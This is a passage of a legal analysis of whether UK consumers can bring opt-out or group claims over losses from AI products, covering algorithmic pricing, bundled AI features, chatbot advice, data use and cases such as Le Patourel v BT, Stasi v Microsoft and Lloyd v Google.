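Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that appears in all three sets of records, and a signed statement of what the user allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already does part of this by recording the limits the user approved, but it does not settle who should bear the loss.

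Losses from AI shopping agents are still uncommon in Britain. Which? says that fully autonomous agents are not readily available here, largely because payment rules require the customer's active consent at the point of sale. Cases could increase quickly if those rules change.

### Prices set by algorithms

Businesses already widely use algorithms to set prices, and customers often benefit. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) warns that these algorithms could also weaken competition, even if the companies never communicate. Suppose two petrol stations both use software that checks the other's price every few minutes. If one cuts its price, the other immediately matches it, so neither gains customers. Software that learns from experience could learn to stop cutting prices, and drivers would pay more even though the stations had never agreed to this. The CMA thinks AI agents could make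 this more likely, but gives no example of it happening.

The closest recent case involved American landlords, though it concerned an alleged exchange of information. In November 2025 RealPage, whose software recommends rents, agreed to settle a lawsuit in which the US Justice Department alleged that the company had used confidential data from competing landlords to keep rents up. Tenants could see their rent but could not know what it would have been otherwise.

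An overcharge of this kind is much like the one on football shirts. Each customer pays a little more, in roughly the same proportion, and almost none of them can tell. Of all the losses from AI products, this one is closest to the cartel overcharges that Parliament had in mind when it created opt-out claims.

Personalised prices are different, because the seller charges people different amounts for the same thing. Some customers may pay less than they would have under a single price, so a group of all customers would include winners and losers. Customers also have trouble spotting the difference, since each sees only one price. In December 2025 the American grocery delivery company Instacart ended tests in which shoppers saw different prices for the same item in the same shop. Several hundred volunteers had to check the same products at the same time to expose the differences. Instacart said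 it had set the prices at random, without using personal data.

Shopping agents could cause less visible losses. The CMA warns that an agent may steer its user towards products that earn more for a business but suit the user less. The shopper may pay the same price as everyone else and still be worse off, because the agent never showed them a better product.

### Personal data and automated decisions

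AI companies use people's data to train models, and agents need access to email, accounts and payment details to work. In May 2025 Meta began training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, who had to object to keep their posts out. Users who did not object lost no money, and the only thing they may have lost is control over their posts. It is hard to say what one person's photographs are worth to a model trained on billions of items. The effect is much the same for every user, and Meta can tell from its account records whose data it holds.

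Companies also use AI to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a lower insurance quote. The CMA warns that AI agents may amplify existing bias and that people may struggle to understand or challenge opaque decisions. In the United States, Derek Mobley alleges that screening software from Workday, which many employers use, disadvantaged him and other applicants over 40. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed him to invite others in that age group to join his claim. Workday denies the allegation.

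A rejected job applicant can't tell whether a younger person with the same record would have got through. Finding out requires results for many applicants, which only the company has. The losses also vary widely, since some applicants would have been turned down anyway and others missed out on a year's salary. A slightly higher insurance quote would be closer to the small losses that opt-out claims are meant for.

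### How the kinds of loss compare

The ratings below are judgements about a typical case.

| Kind of loss | Size per person | Same for all users? | Can users notice? | Do records identify those affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying more for a bundled AI feature | Small: A$40 to A$60 a year in Australia, about £25 in the UK | The extra charge is; the loss depends on who would have switched | They can see the price rise but may miss the cheaper plan | Yes for those who paid, no for those who would have switched |
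| AI feature worse than advertised | Small for a subscription, larger for a device | Partly: same product, but buyers value the feature differently | Easily if it is missing, rarely if it works badly | Usually, through purchases or accounts |
| Acting on a wrong answer | Nothing to thousands of pounds | No | Often late or never | Poorly: the provider cannot see what the user did next |
| Agent buys or cancels wrongly | Usually the price of one purchase or booking | No, though one fault may affect many people | Usually, but the cause may be unclear | Partly: several companies each hold a piece |
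| Coordinated algorithmic prices | Small per purchase, more for rent | Largely | Almost never | Yes for accounts and tenancies, poorly for cash sales |
| Personalised prices | Usually small | No, and some people pay less | Rarely | Yes, if the seller keeps each price it offered |
| Use of personal data | Little or no money | Largely | Rarely | Usually, through accounts |
| Unfair automated decisions | Small for a quote, very large for a job | No | They see the decision but rarely the unfairness | Yes for those assessed, not for those treated unfairly |

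## Which AI losses can be claimed under the present regime?

People who lose money through an AI product can be part of an opt-out claim only if the loss came from an anti-competitive agreement or an abuse of a dominant position. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Rowntree v PRS* (2026), a case about songwriters' royalties, the Tribunal held that section 47B, which provides for collective proceedings, does not give anyone a claim, so class members must already have competition claims of their own.

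The table shows which breach of competition law, if any, could lie behind each kind of loss.

| Kind of loss | Possible breach of competition law |
|---|---|
| Paying more for a bundled AI feature | Abuse, if a dominant company made buyers of one product take the AI feature too |
| AI feature worse than advertised | None; misleading advertising falls under consumer law |
| Acting on a wrong answer | None |
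| Agent buys or cancels wrongly | None for a mistake; possibly abuse if a dominant provider steered purchases towards its own products |
| Coordinated algorithmic prices | An anti-competitive agreement, if competitors cooperated |
| Personalised prices | Abuse, if the seller is dominant and the prices are unfair |
| Use of personal data | Abuse, if a dominant company imposed unfair terms |
| Unfair automated decisions | Usually none |

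### What the two prohibitions require

The Chapter I prohibition covers agreements between businesses, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices". A concerted practice is cooperation that stops short of an agreement, such as competitors telling one another what they plan to charge. Any of these is prohibited only if it has the object or effect of restricting competition in the UK. Price-fixing has that object by its nature, so a claimant can establish the breach without proving that prices rose. The claimant must still prove a loss to win damages.

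The Chapter II prohibition can apply to a company acting alone. The claimant has to define a market and prove both that the company dominates it and that it abused its dominance, since dominance alone is lawful. Roughly, a company is dominant if it can act without worrying much about its competitors or customers. A market share above 50 per cent creates a strong presumption of dominance, according to the Court of Appeal's *Justin Le Patourel v BT Group PLC & Anor (II)* (2025). Abuse can mean exploiting customers directly, for example through unfair prices, or weakening competitors so that customers end up with a worse deal. The Tribunal requires "strong and compelling evidence" of abuse, partly because abuse can lead to very large fines.

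These rules leave out many sellers of AI products. If a company with a tenth of the market sells a chatbot subscription for twice what it is worth, Chapter II doesn't apply, no matter how many people overpay.

### Competitors that use the same pricing software

Competitors who fix prices break Chapter I even if they use software to do it. In 2016 the CMA fined Trod, an online seller of posters, £163,371. Trod and a rival had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had set their repricing software to carry out the agreement.

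A breach is harder to prove when competitors never speak to each other but all use the same supplier's software. In one such case, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system had sent agencies a message saying it would cap their online discounts at 3 per cent. The court held that judges could presume an agency had gone along with the cap if it knew of the message, unless it objected publicly or produced other evidence that it had not. UK courts normally still follow EU competition rulings from before Brexit took full effect.

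British tenants could use the same reasoning if landlords fed confidential rents into shared software, as the US Justice Department alleged against RealPage's customers. They would have to show that each landlord knew, or should have realised, that competitors were doing the same and that the software used everyone's data to recommend rents. Contracts, sales presentations and records of what data went into the software could help. If the software raised a £1,200 monthly rent by 2 per cent, a tenant would pay an extra £288 a year, and 100,000 tenants would lose £28.8 million. This fairly conventional cartel claim is the strongest candidate among the AI losses.

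Chapter I does not cover the two petrol stations whose owners have no contact but whose separate programs learn not to cut prices, because companies may watch and respond to their competitors' prices. A lawyer might argue that the two stations were jointly dominant and had abused that position, but charging the same high price as a competitor isn't obviously an abuse.

### Charging too much: the BT case

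An AI company could also be liable under Chapter II if it was dominant and charged an unfair price. The first opt-out claim to reach trial was about unfair prices, and the class lost.

Justin Le Patourel sued BT for more than £1 billion on behalf of about 3.7 million customers who had a BT landline with no broadband, or who bought broadband under a separate contract. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, had provisionally found in 2017 that BT was overcharging for line rental, and BT had agreed to cut the price by £7 a month for people who bought only a landline.

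A price must be both excessive and unfair to be an abuse. To decide whether it is excessive, the Competition Appeal Tribunal compares it with the cost of the service plus a reasonable profit. In *Justin Le Patourel v BT Group PLC* (2024), each line cost £14.19 a month in 2017/18, and a profit margin of 13.5 per cent brought the benchmark to £16.40. BT's customers paid £24.59 on average, 49.9 per cent more. Over seven years the excess ranged from 25 to 49.9 per cent. The Tribunal treated any excess of 20 per cent or more as significant, so it found the prices excessive.

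The Tribunal then found that BT's prices were not unfair. According to *Le Patourel v BT* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, BT gave customers something extra for their money, including UK call centres, a service that blocked scam callers and a brand that people valued. Customers could also leave, and about 15 per cent switched each year. The Tribunal inferred that many of those who had not yet switched valued BT, and rejected the argument that BT was exploiting people who paid little attention to prices. That inference is open to question, since people also stay with a supplier because they haven't checked the alternatives.

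Le Patourel sought permission to appeal, arguing among other things that the excess was larger than in some cases where prices had been unfair. The Court of Appeal refused in August 2025. According to *Final line call from the Court of Appeal* (2025), published by Brick Court Chambers, whose members included BT's barristers, the court regarded most of the complaints as attacks on the Tribunal's findings of fact. BT was entitled to recover 85 per cent of its costs.

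A similar claim over a chatbot subscription would probably be weaker. Dominance would be harder to prove, because subscribers can choose between ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and others. It would also be hard to decide what share of the company's costs subscribers should bear. BT argued that landline-only customers should bear about £242 million a year of the costs shared with its other consumer services, but the Tribunal allowed £100 million. An AI company spends most of its training budget on models that serve free users, subscribers and businesses. It could assign a large share of that cost to subscribers and argue that £20 a month barely covers its costs. Even if the Tribunal rejected the company's accounts, it might still find that subscribers valued the product enough to justify the price.

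Unfair-price claims continue. For example, estate agents have a proposed £1.1 billion claim against the property website Rightmove over allegedly excessive fees, according to Law360's *Rightmove Alone Would Gain If £1B Claim Is Opt-In, CAT Told*.

### Unfair treatment that is not an abuse

A dominant company can treat customers poorly without breaking competition law. The clearest example is Justin Gutmann's claim over boundary fares, which let rail passengers with a London Travelcard pay only for the part of a journey outside its zones. Passengers who bought an ordinary ticket instead paid twice for part of the trip. Gutmann argued that train companies had abused their dominance by making boundary fares too hard to get and doing too little to publicise them.

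The Tribunal dismissed the claims in October 2025. It held that a dominant company has no duty under competition law to help every customer find the lowest price or the best product, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Competition Appeal Tribunal Rejects Consumer Class Action Against Train Operating Companies*. It also wrote that "competition law is not a general law of consumer protection", and the Court of Appeal endorsed that passage in 2026. But in the same passage the Tribunal accepted that the idea of unfair exploitation should develop with "new patterns of commerce", which could include selling through AI agents.

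The Court of Appeal heard a claim against the Performing Right Society, which collects royalties when people play or perform its members' music. Because of faulty data, the Society cannot match some of the money to a songwriter or publisher, so it divides that money in proportion to the royalties it can match. David Rowntree, Blur's drummer, argued that this was unfair to songwriters because they had probably earned a larger share of it.

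The Tribunal struck out the claim in August 2025. Rowntree had not explained what a fair division would look like, and the Society's method would not be abusive merely because a better one existed. The Tribunal also noted that the class was "in a manner of speaking, suing itself", because the Society is a non-profit body and most of its members are songwriters. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Miles added that nobody can know who earned the unmatched money, so no songwriter can say that a particular sum was theirs.

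A claim that a dominant company's AI ranked or rewarded some users unfairly would face the same difficulty. The claimant would need to describe a fair system and explain why the company's departure from it was an abuse, not just show that a different system would have suited the class better.

The case against the water companies failed for a different reason. Professor Carolyn Roberts alleges that six companies under-reported pollution, which led Ofwat, the water regulator, to let them charge households more. The Tribunal refused to certify her claims in March 2025 because section 18(8) of the Water Industry Act 1991 limits the remedies for breaching a water company's licence. The Court of Appeal agreed by two to one, according to its summary of *Professor Carolyn Roberts and others v. Severn Trent Water Limited* (2026). The majority reasoned that Ofwat had trusted the figures only because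 the licences required the companies to report them, so the claims depended on a breach of the licence. Lord Justice Zacaroli dissented because he thought a claimant could prove the abuse without relying on that breach.

The Supreme Court will now hear the case, according to *Supreme Court grants permission to appeal in Water Cases collective actions* (2026), an announcement by Roberts's solicitors, RPC. The refusal to certify the claims gives little guidance on what counts as abuse, because the Tribunal would have certified them if the 1991 Act had not barred them. It also noted that a direct challenge to the water companies' prices as unfair would have been different, according to the law firm Peters & Peters. An AI claim would face the same obstacle only if a statute covering the relevant industry limited remedies in a similar way.

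### How a complaint about software licences became an abuse claim

Dr Maria Luisa Stasi's claim against Microsoft shows how a complaint about software prices can meet the requirements of Chapter II. It concerns Windows Server, an operating system that many organisations run on computers they rent over the internet, either from Microsoft's own cloud service, Azure, or from competitors such as Amazon and Google.

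Stasi alleges that Microsoft charges competing cloud companies more for Windows Server than it charges Azure users. She also alleges that organisations with certain licences can reuse them on Azure for free but must pay again to use the software with a competitor. She is claiming more than £1.7 billion for about 59,000 organisations, an average of roughly £29,000 each.

Charging too much would not be enough by itself, as the BT case showed. In the Competition Appeal Tribunal case *Dr Maria Luisa Stasi v Microsoft Corporation* (2026), Stasi argues that Microsoft dominates the market for paid server operating systems and uses that power to weaken competition in the neighbouring market for cloud services, so customers pay more.

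Microsoft argued that the Tribunal could separate lawful from unlawful conduct only by testing whether an equally efficient competitor could still make a profit. The Tribunal disagreed, because Stasi's main argument is that Amazon and Google remain in the market but compete less hard for Windows customers. It thought this theory was new but arguable. The CMA had concluded in July 2025 that Microsoft's licensing harmed competition in cloud services, which made it likely that Stasi would have evidence at trial.

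The Tribunal certified the claim as opt-out in April 2026, calling it "an apparently viable claim with a good prospect of success". But it thought Stasi's economist had probably overstated the damages by assuming that, without the abuse, competitors' prices would fall by the whole difference between what they paid and what Azure users paid.

### Could the Copilot price rise be a tying claim?

A lawyer bringing an opt-out claim over the Copilot price rise, about £25 a year for the Personal plan in Britain, would probably allege tying, which means making customers who want one product take another as well. In the best-known European precedent, the European Commission found in 2004 that Microsoft had abused its dominance by building Media Player into Windows. An EU court upheld that finding in 2007.

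**Market.** The class representative would have to show that office software and AI assistants are separate products. This looks achievable, since people subscribe to ChatGPT without buying a word processor, and Microsoft kept a plan without Copilot. Microsoft might answer that AI help is becoming an ordinary feature of office software, as spellchecking did. The representative would also have to define the market for home office software. Microsoft's share would be larger if that market covered only paid subscriptions and left out free alternatives such as Google Docs. Stasi's claim faces a similar problem, because her market definition leaves out free server software and the CMA's includes it.

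A market share above 50 per cent over several years would create the presumption of dominance. In 2024 the European Commission took the provisional view that Microsoft was dominant in online office software for businesses, in a case about tying its Teams chat service to Office. The case ended in 2025 with promises from Microsoft and no finding that it had broken the law. The provisional view is useful evidence, but home users may have more alternatives than large companies do.

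To prove coercion, the representative would have to show that customers could not get the office software without Copilot, but existing subscribers could do so by moving to the cheaper Classic plan. The representative could argue that this plan was not a real option because few people knew about it. That argument is difficult after the boundary fares ruling, under which a dominant company has no duty to guide customers to its cheapest product. A customer whom Microsoft refused to sell a plan without Copilot would have a much better argument.

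**Effect.** The representative would need evidence that adding Copilot to Office weakened competing assistants, perhaps because people who had already paid for one assistant did not try another. Customers' annoyance at getting Copilot would not be enough. The *Stasi* ruling helps because it accepts as arguable that a company can harm competition without driving anyone out of the market. But Stasi could point to detailed CMA findings on that question, and the CMA's Copilot investigation has not yet produced any.

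If the proper comparison is a world in which Microsoft offered both plans openly, each person who would have chosen Classic lost £25 a year. But the comparison must remove only the unlawful conduct, so Microsoft could argue that it would have raised the price of the office software anyway, much as it argues in *Stasi* that it might have ended the price difference by charging Azure customers more.

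Coercion is the weakest step in a tying claim against Microsoft. The Australian regulator's consumer law case depends on there being a cheaper plan that Microsoft failed to mention, but a tying claim would have to treat that plan as not really available. Even if the Tribunal accepted this, the representative would still have to prove harm to rival assistants, although ChatGPT became popular without being attached to any office software.

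### AI search

Google shows its AI Overviews above the ordinary search results, so publishers and rival services could accuse it of self-preferencing, or using power in one market to favour your own product in another. Dominance would be fairly easy to prove, since the CMA says more than 90 per cent of UK searches take place on Google. The European Commission has already treated self-preferencing in search as an abuse. It fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for giving its own shopping comparison service better placement than competitors', and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

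Consumers would find their loss hard to claim because they pay nothing to search. If an AI Overview is worse than the website it pushes down the page, they lose quality and perhaps some time. Facebook users face a similar problem in claiming payment for the use of their data. Meta has told the Court of Appeal that competition law does not allow such an award, according to Law360's *Meta Tries To Trim Facebook Users' UK Class Action*.

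Businesses are in a better position because they pay for advertising. In August 2026 the Tribunal certified an opt-out claim in which advertisers accuse Google of abusing its dominance in general search, search advertising and other markets. Their economist estimates the damages at about £5 billion, according to Willkie's *UK tribunal certifies £5 billion class action against Google* (2026). Solicitor News' *Google faces £3 billion UK legal claim over alleged advertising market abuse* (2026) reports a separate proposed claim, for up to £3 billion, alleging that Google favoured its own advertising technology. A publisher that lost visitors to AI Overviews could make a similar argument.

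If a dominant company's shopping agent steered consumers towards the company's own, more expensive products, the consumers would pay the difference. They would still have to prove that the agent's choices harmed competition, because giving a customer bad advice isn't in itself an abuse of dominance.

### Has anyone brought a claim over an AI product?

Web and news searches in late 2026 found no collective claim in the Tribunal about an AI product, though they could have missed a recent or little-reported application. Other technology claims are common. In October 2026 the Tribunal provisionally allowed a £6.3 billion claim against Amazon over allegedly inflated prices, on condition that it is coordinated with two existing claims (Law360, *Amazon £6B Price Inflation Class Action Gets Provisional OK*). App developers have a £2 billion claim against Apple over the rules on how apps ask to use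 people's data (Law360, *Apple Hit With £2B UK Claim Over App Tracking Rules*).

The advertisers' claim against Google is the closest to AI search, and *Stasi* is the closest to bundled AI software. In both, as is usual, a powerful company is accused of using its position to make customers pay more.

### Are these consumer complaints in disguise?

Comments by several law firms support the criticism that claimants dress up consumer complaints as competition claims. Cooley's *Blurred Lines and Flat Notes* calls the songwriters' claim another example of using the regime "creatively". Slaughter and May's *Competition Appeal Tribunal Rejects Proposed Claims in Water Collective Proceedings* (2025) counts the water claims among newer "non-traditional" ones. Squire Patton Boggs' *Supreme Court Grants Permission to Appeal in Opt-Out Environmental Claim* describes the Tribunal as the only place to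 bring an American-style opt-out claim, and the water case as arguably an attempt to stretch the regime.

Claimant lawyers can reply that Parliament expressly included unfair treatment of customers in the Chapter II prohibition. Section 18 of the Competition Act 1998 lists "unfair purchase or selling prices" and "other unfair trading conditions" as examples of abuse, so a claimant can plead directly that a monopoly overcharges households. The Tribunal has not ruled out claims about unfair treatment either. Competition Bulletin's *Boundary Fares* (2025) argues that the rail judgment leaves room for similar claims in future. RPC, which is acting for the claimant in the water case, says that ruling leaves consumers with no remedy from either the courts or regulators.

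The reply is convincing where customers have little choice of supplier, as with water. The Tribunal can also reject weak claims, but this may take years. Two of the boundary fares cases began in 2019, and the Tribunal dismissed them in 2025.

The reply is much less convincing for most AI losses, because the seller may have plenty of competitors and the customer's complaint is usually that the seller misled them. To turn the Copilot complaint into an opt-out claim, lawyers and economists would have to spend months arguing about Microsoft's market share and the effect on rival assistants. The Tribunal could then decide the case without ruling on whether Microsoft's emails were misleading.

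## What can users do when no competition law was broken?

A user who paid for a falsely advertised AI product, or lost money by following a chatbot's advice, may still have a good legal claim. Consumer law, contract, negligence and data protection all cover AI products to some extent, and none of them requires proof that the seller dominates a market. But only competition claims can go to the Tribunal as opt-out claims. Other claimants have to sue alone, sign up to a group claim or use an old High Court procedure that rarely suits claims for damages.

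| Right | What the user can get | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and description (Consumer Rights Act 2015) | Repair, repeat service, money off or damages | Free products are mostly outside it |
| Misleading selling | Refund within 90 days, fixed discount or damages | No private claim over facts the seller left out |
| Misrepresentation | Cancellation of the contract or damages | Each buyer must have relied on the false statement |
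| Negligence | Damages | Courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss |
| Defective products (Consumer Protection Act 1987) | Damages without proof of fault | Covers injury and property damage, not lost money |
| Data protection | Compensation for financial loss or distress | Each person must prove harm |

### Products that fall short of their description

Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, paid-for digital content, such as software, must be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. If it isn't, the seller must repair or replace it. If that fails, the buyer can get a price reduction, up to a full refund. A service provider must use reasonable care and skill, and if it doesn't, it must redo the work or reduce the price. A chatbot subscription could count as digital content or as a service.

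The Act would suit the buyer of a tool like Workado's, which was allegedly far less accurate at spotting AI-written text than the company advertised. The buyer would have to show that the product didn't match its description, but not that anyone acted carelessly. Proving the mismatch would mean running the tool on a few hundred texts of known origin, which is a lot of work to get back a £10 subscription.

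Claims about general chatbots are weaker because their makers promise less. Even a buyer who won might get only a few pounds off the subscription. To recover a tax penalty caused by a wrong answer, the buyer would have to prove that the seller should have foreseen that kind of loss. People who use a free chatbot have few rights under the Act, which mostly applies when the consumer has paid.

A company's statements to a customer about its service can become part of the contract if the customer took them into account when deciding to buy. Jason Wagner, whom Expedia's chatbot misled about a holiday refund, might have relied on this rule if he had booked in England.

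### Misleading selling

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans traders from misleading consumers, through false statements or by leaving out something important. The CMA can enforce the ban and order refunds. A customer who wants to sue has to rely on regulations from 2008. Ministers kept the rules on private claims in those regulations when the Act took effect in April 2025. Under those rules a customer can undo a purchase within 90 days or take a discount of 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, depending on how serious the deception was. On a £20 monthly subscription, the lowest discount is worth £5 a month.

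The 2008 rules give customers no claim over omissions, but Microsoft 365 subscribers mainly complain that nobody told them about the cheaper Classic plan. They would have to argue that Microsoft's messages were deceptive as a whole because they presented paying more and cancelling as the only choices. Each subscriber would also have to show that the deception was a significant factor in their decision to pay, which would be hard for someone whose plan renewed automatically and who never opened the email.

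The older law of misrepresentation also covers false statements that persuade someone to sign a contract. It is useful to sole traders and small firms, which can't use the consumer rules for business purchases. A florist who bought AI bookkeeping software because the seller falsely said that it filed tax returns could cancel the contract or claim damages. The seller would then have to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe what it had said.

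### Wrong advice

Someone with no useful contract can sue for negligence. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a statement on how existing law applies to harm from AI. Courts don't have to follow it, but leading technology barristers wrote it and there are few decided cases. Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement, reports in the summary *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that careless users of AI and developers of narrowly targeted applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. Companies that build general-purpose models are much less likely to be liable when someone uses the model in an unforeseeable or poorly tested way.

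Most of these losses are financial, and English courts are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that costs someone money without injuring them or damaging their property. They do so mainly when the defendant took responsibility for advice and the claimant reasonably relied on it. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, which discusses the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's January 2026 draft, applies the same test to chatbots.

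The test is fairly easy to meet when a business uses a chatbot to answer its own customers. The taskforce thinks a business will generally be liable for careless false statements if it held the chatbot out as speaking on its behalf. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) adds that the same applies if the business adopted or authorised the statement. For example, an airline that put a chatbot on its refunds page could hardly argue that passengers were wrong to believe what it said about refunds.

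This requirement is much harder to meet when someone asks a general chatbot about tax. The provider doesn't know what the user will do with the answer and has usually warned that it may be wrong. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* advises businesses to give such warnings, but a warning may not be decisive. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* suggests that a company marketing an "intelligent assistant" may have promised help comparable to a human secretary's. That argument is plausible for a paid product sold as a financial adviser, but weak for a free one that tells users to check important facts.

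### Defective products and software

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products even if they took care. The taskforce thinks it covers AI built into a physical product, such as a robot, but probably not AI that is purely software.

The Law Commission is looking at whether to change this. The Law Commission, in *Product Liability* (2025), its terms of reference for the review, wrote that the Act was "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. It opened a consultation on 8 October 2026, which closes on 14 January 2027. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability* page, the provisional proposals would:

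- count software and AI systems as products, including those people download
- let courts presume a defect when proof is exceptionally difficult, unless the defendant shows otherwise
- make online marketplaces potentially liable
- compensate people for destroyed or corrupted data.

The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act. Northern Ireland is due to adopt the EU's new product liability rules sooner, by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*.

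These changes would help someone whose AI agent deleted their family photographs, but would do little for a subscriber who paid too much or a taxpayer who used the wrong rate. The Act covers injury and some property damage, and the listed proposals would add psychiatric harm and lost data but not ordinary financial loss.

### Personal data

A company that breaks data protection law must compensate people for the financial loss or distress the breach causes them. Someone who was refused a loan because an automated system used wrong information about them could have a substantial claim. They can also ask the company for a copy of the data it holds on them, which may reveal the mistake. Someone whose old holiday photographs were used to train a model would find it much harder to show any loss, and may not have been distressed.

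### Signing up to a group claim

Outside competition law, people with similar claims can ask the High Court for a group litigation order. One judge then manages all the claims, often trying a few test cases first, and the result binds everyone on the register. But people have to join, and a solicitor must check that each person qualifies, advise them and take them on as a client. In *Lloyd v Google LLC*, the Supreme Court's leading judgment on group claims outside competition law, Lord Leggatt (2021) pointed out that these first steps alone can cost more than a claim worth a few hundred pounds.

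An employee of the supermarket chain Morrisons put the personal data of about 100,000 colleagues on the internet. Fewer than 10,000 of them joined the group claim, even though they worked for the same company and had an obvious grievance. An AI company's customers are more scattered and less likely to know that anything went wrong, so a smaller share would probably join.

### Why Lloyd v Google failed

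A representative action lets one person sue in the High Court on behalf of others without anyone having to sign up. Richard Lloyd, a former head of Which?, tried to use this procedure against Google. He alleged that for several months in 2011 and 2012 Google got round the privacy settings on iPhones by placing a cookie, a small file that can track browsing, on people's phones, and that it used what it learned to sell targeted advertising. Lloyd sued on behalf of more than four million people in England and Wales and suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. A litigation funder, Therium, backed the case.

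The representative must have "the same interest" in the claim as everyone else. Leggatt read this generously, so members' cases can differ as long as an argument that helps some of them doesn't harm others. Members don't have to agree to the claim or even know about it, and the judgment normally binds them, so the procedure can work much like an opt-out claim. A judge can also let members leave the claim. The iPhone users had no conflict with one another, and they all shared the question of whether Google had broken the law.

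The problem was calculating damages, which English courts set to put each person, as nearly as possible, where they would have been without the wrong. Some of the iPhone users were online constantly and others hardly at all, and Google had collected different kinds of information about each. Working out what each was owed would have meant assessing them individually, which isn't possible in a representative action.

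Lloyd's lawyers tried to avoid this by claiming only for a loss they said every user shared, the loss of control over their data. They argued that each user was owed the same sum for it, even if nobody had lost money or been upset.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. The Data Protection Act 1998, which applied at the time, gave compensation for damage or distress that a breach caused. It did not treat the breach itself as damage.

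Lord Leggatt added that the claim would have failed even if the Act had allowed compensation for loss of control. A person could belong to the class after visiting only one website that used Google's advertising service, and Lloyd offered no evidence that any particular member had done more. The court therefore had to value the claim of someone who had received a cookie but whose browsing Google might never have tracked, and that claim was too trivial for damages. Lloyd also suggested awarding the fee that Google would have had to pay for permission, but permission to place a cookie without collecting anything through it would have been worth nothing.

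If Lloyd had relied on what Google did to individual users, the court would have had to examine four million cases. Without evidence about individual users, he had no basis for damages. A competition claim avoids this problem because section 47C(2) of the Competition Act 1998 lets the Tribunal make one award for the whole class.

The ruling did not cover the data protection law that replaced the 1998 Act. The newer law expressly allows compensation for distress alone, but this is unlikely to help a case like Lloyd's, because distress also varies from person to person.

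### Why the DeepMind patients' claim failed

After *Lloyd*, one promising alternative was to sue for misuse of private information, a separate legal wrong. Courts can award damages for the loss of control itself in such cases, and Leggatt had written that facts like Lloyd's would suit an award based on the data's commercial value.

Andrew Prismall tried this route after dropping a data protection claim because of *Lloyd*. He was a patient of the Royal Free London NHS trust, which gave Google and its AI company DeepMind identifiable medical records in October 2015 and then a live feed of data until September 2017. The companies were developing Streams, an app for detecting acute kidney injury, but their contract also let them use the data more widely, including to build up their commercial capabilities. Nobody asked the patients for consent. Prismall sued on behalf of about 1.6 million people.

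*Prismall v Google*, the Court of Appeal's judgment (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024), records the Information Commissioner's finding that DeepMind's use of patients' records did not fully comply with data protection law. DeepMind accepted that it had got things wrong. So the patients had a real grievance, and both sides agreed that individual claims might still succeed if they were not out of time.

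The difficulty was again that the claim could rest only on what all 1.6 million people had in common. A claim for misuse of private information succeeds only if the person could reasonably expect the information to stay private and the matter is more than trivial. Both sides accepted that, after *Lloyd*, every member needed a realistic chance of winning. The High Court therefore considered the member with the weakest possible case. Kamil (2023), in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, explains that this imaginary patient had made only one visit. The information about them was trivial, and they might have made it public themselves. Such a patient had no realistic claim, so the judge ended the case for everyone. The Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024. Evans (2024), in *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*, warns that a claim cut down to what all members share may have no real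 chance of success.

Prismall asked to narrow the class to people whose records had some medical content. The narrower class would still have included patients who had talked publicly about their treatment, as Prismall had done in press interviews. Removing them would have required finding out what each patient had told other people.

The Court of Appeal expected that representative actions over private information would always be "very difficult to bring". BCLP's *Court of Appeal considers the test for CPR 19.8 representative actions* explains that this is because whether someone can expect privacy depends on their own circumstances. If a chatbot company misused its customers' conversations, a class of all its users would include people who had only asked for recipes and may have had no reason to expect privacy. People whose public posts were used to train a model would have an even weaker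 case, because they had published the information themselves.

*Prismall* was about how an AI company obtained and used medical records, so it is not quite a test of AI training. The companies got ethical approval for a machine-learning project to predict kidney injury, but according to their evidence that was part of a wider plan they never pursued. The claim would probably have failed for the same reason if DeepMind had trained a model on the records.

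### What a representative can still claim

Representative actions for damages remain possible when everyone's loss can be worked out in the same way. Leggatt's examples were a company that wrongly charges every customer the same fixed fee and a product with a defect that reduces its value by the same amount for every buyer.

An AI tool much less accurate than its description could fit the example of the defective product. Suppose 50,000 people each paid £120 for a year's subscription to a tool worth half that. Each would have lost £60, for a total of £3 million, and the seller's records would show who had paid. The seller could reply that some buyers got a discount or used the tool for something it did well. Differences in price are easy to deal with, but differences in use could still require the court to look at each buyer individually.

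The Copilot price rise looks like a fixed fee, since each subscriber on a given plan paid the same extra amount. But only those who would have chosen Classic lost anything by not hearing about that option. Lawyers could try to avoid this problem by arguing that the contract term allowing the price rise was unfair and so didn't bind consumers. Everyone on a given plan would then have overpaid by the same amount. Microsoft would have a strong reply, which is that it gave notice and let people cancel.

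A representative can also ask the court to decide only the shared questions. Lord Leggatt saw no legitimate objection to a claim for a declaration that Google had broken the law and that anyone who suffered damage was entitled to compensation. Users could then have relied on that ruling in their own claims. In New Zealand, about 3,000 homeowners who said their insurer had misled them about earthquake repairs were automatically included in the first stage of a similar arrangement, but had to come forward individually for the second.

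The two-stage approach can work when each person has a damaged house to claim for, but it is much less attractive when each has lost £25. The first stage produces no money, so funders get nothing back unless enough people come forward afterwards. If a million subscribers had each lost £25 and a tenth of them claimed, as in the Morrisons case, the total would be £2.5 million, and lawyers would still have to prove 100,000 separate losses. Lord Leggatt thought this was doubtless why the claimants in *Lloyd* didn't propose a declaration. Harbord and Owen, in *Lloyd v Google [2021] UKSC 50*, also suggest that practical difficulties could make the approach unviable.

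Funders face a further risk even when the court can award one sum to everybody, because the Supreme Court left open whether a funder can take a share of the damages without each person's consent.

### A wrong answer about a delayed flight

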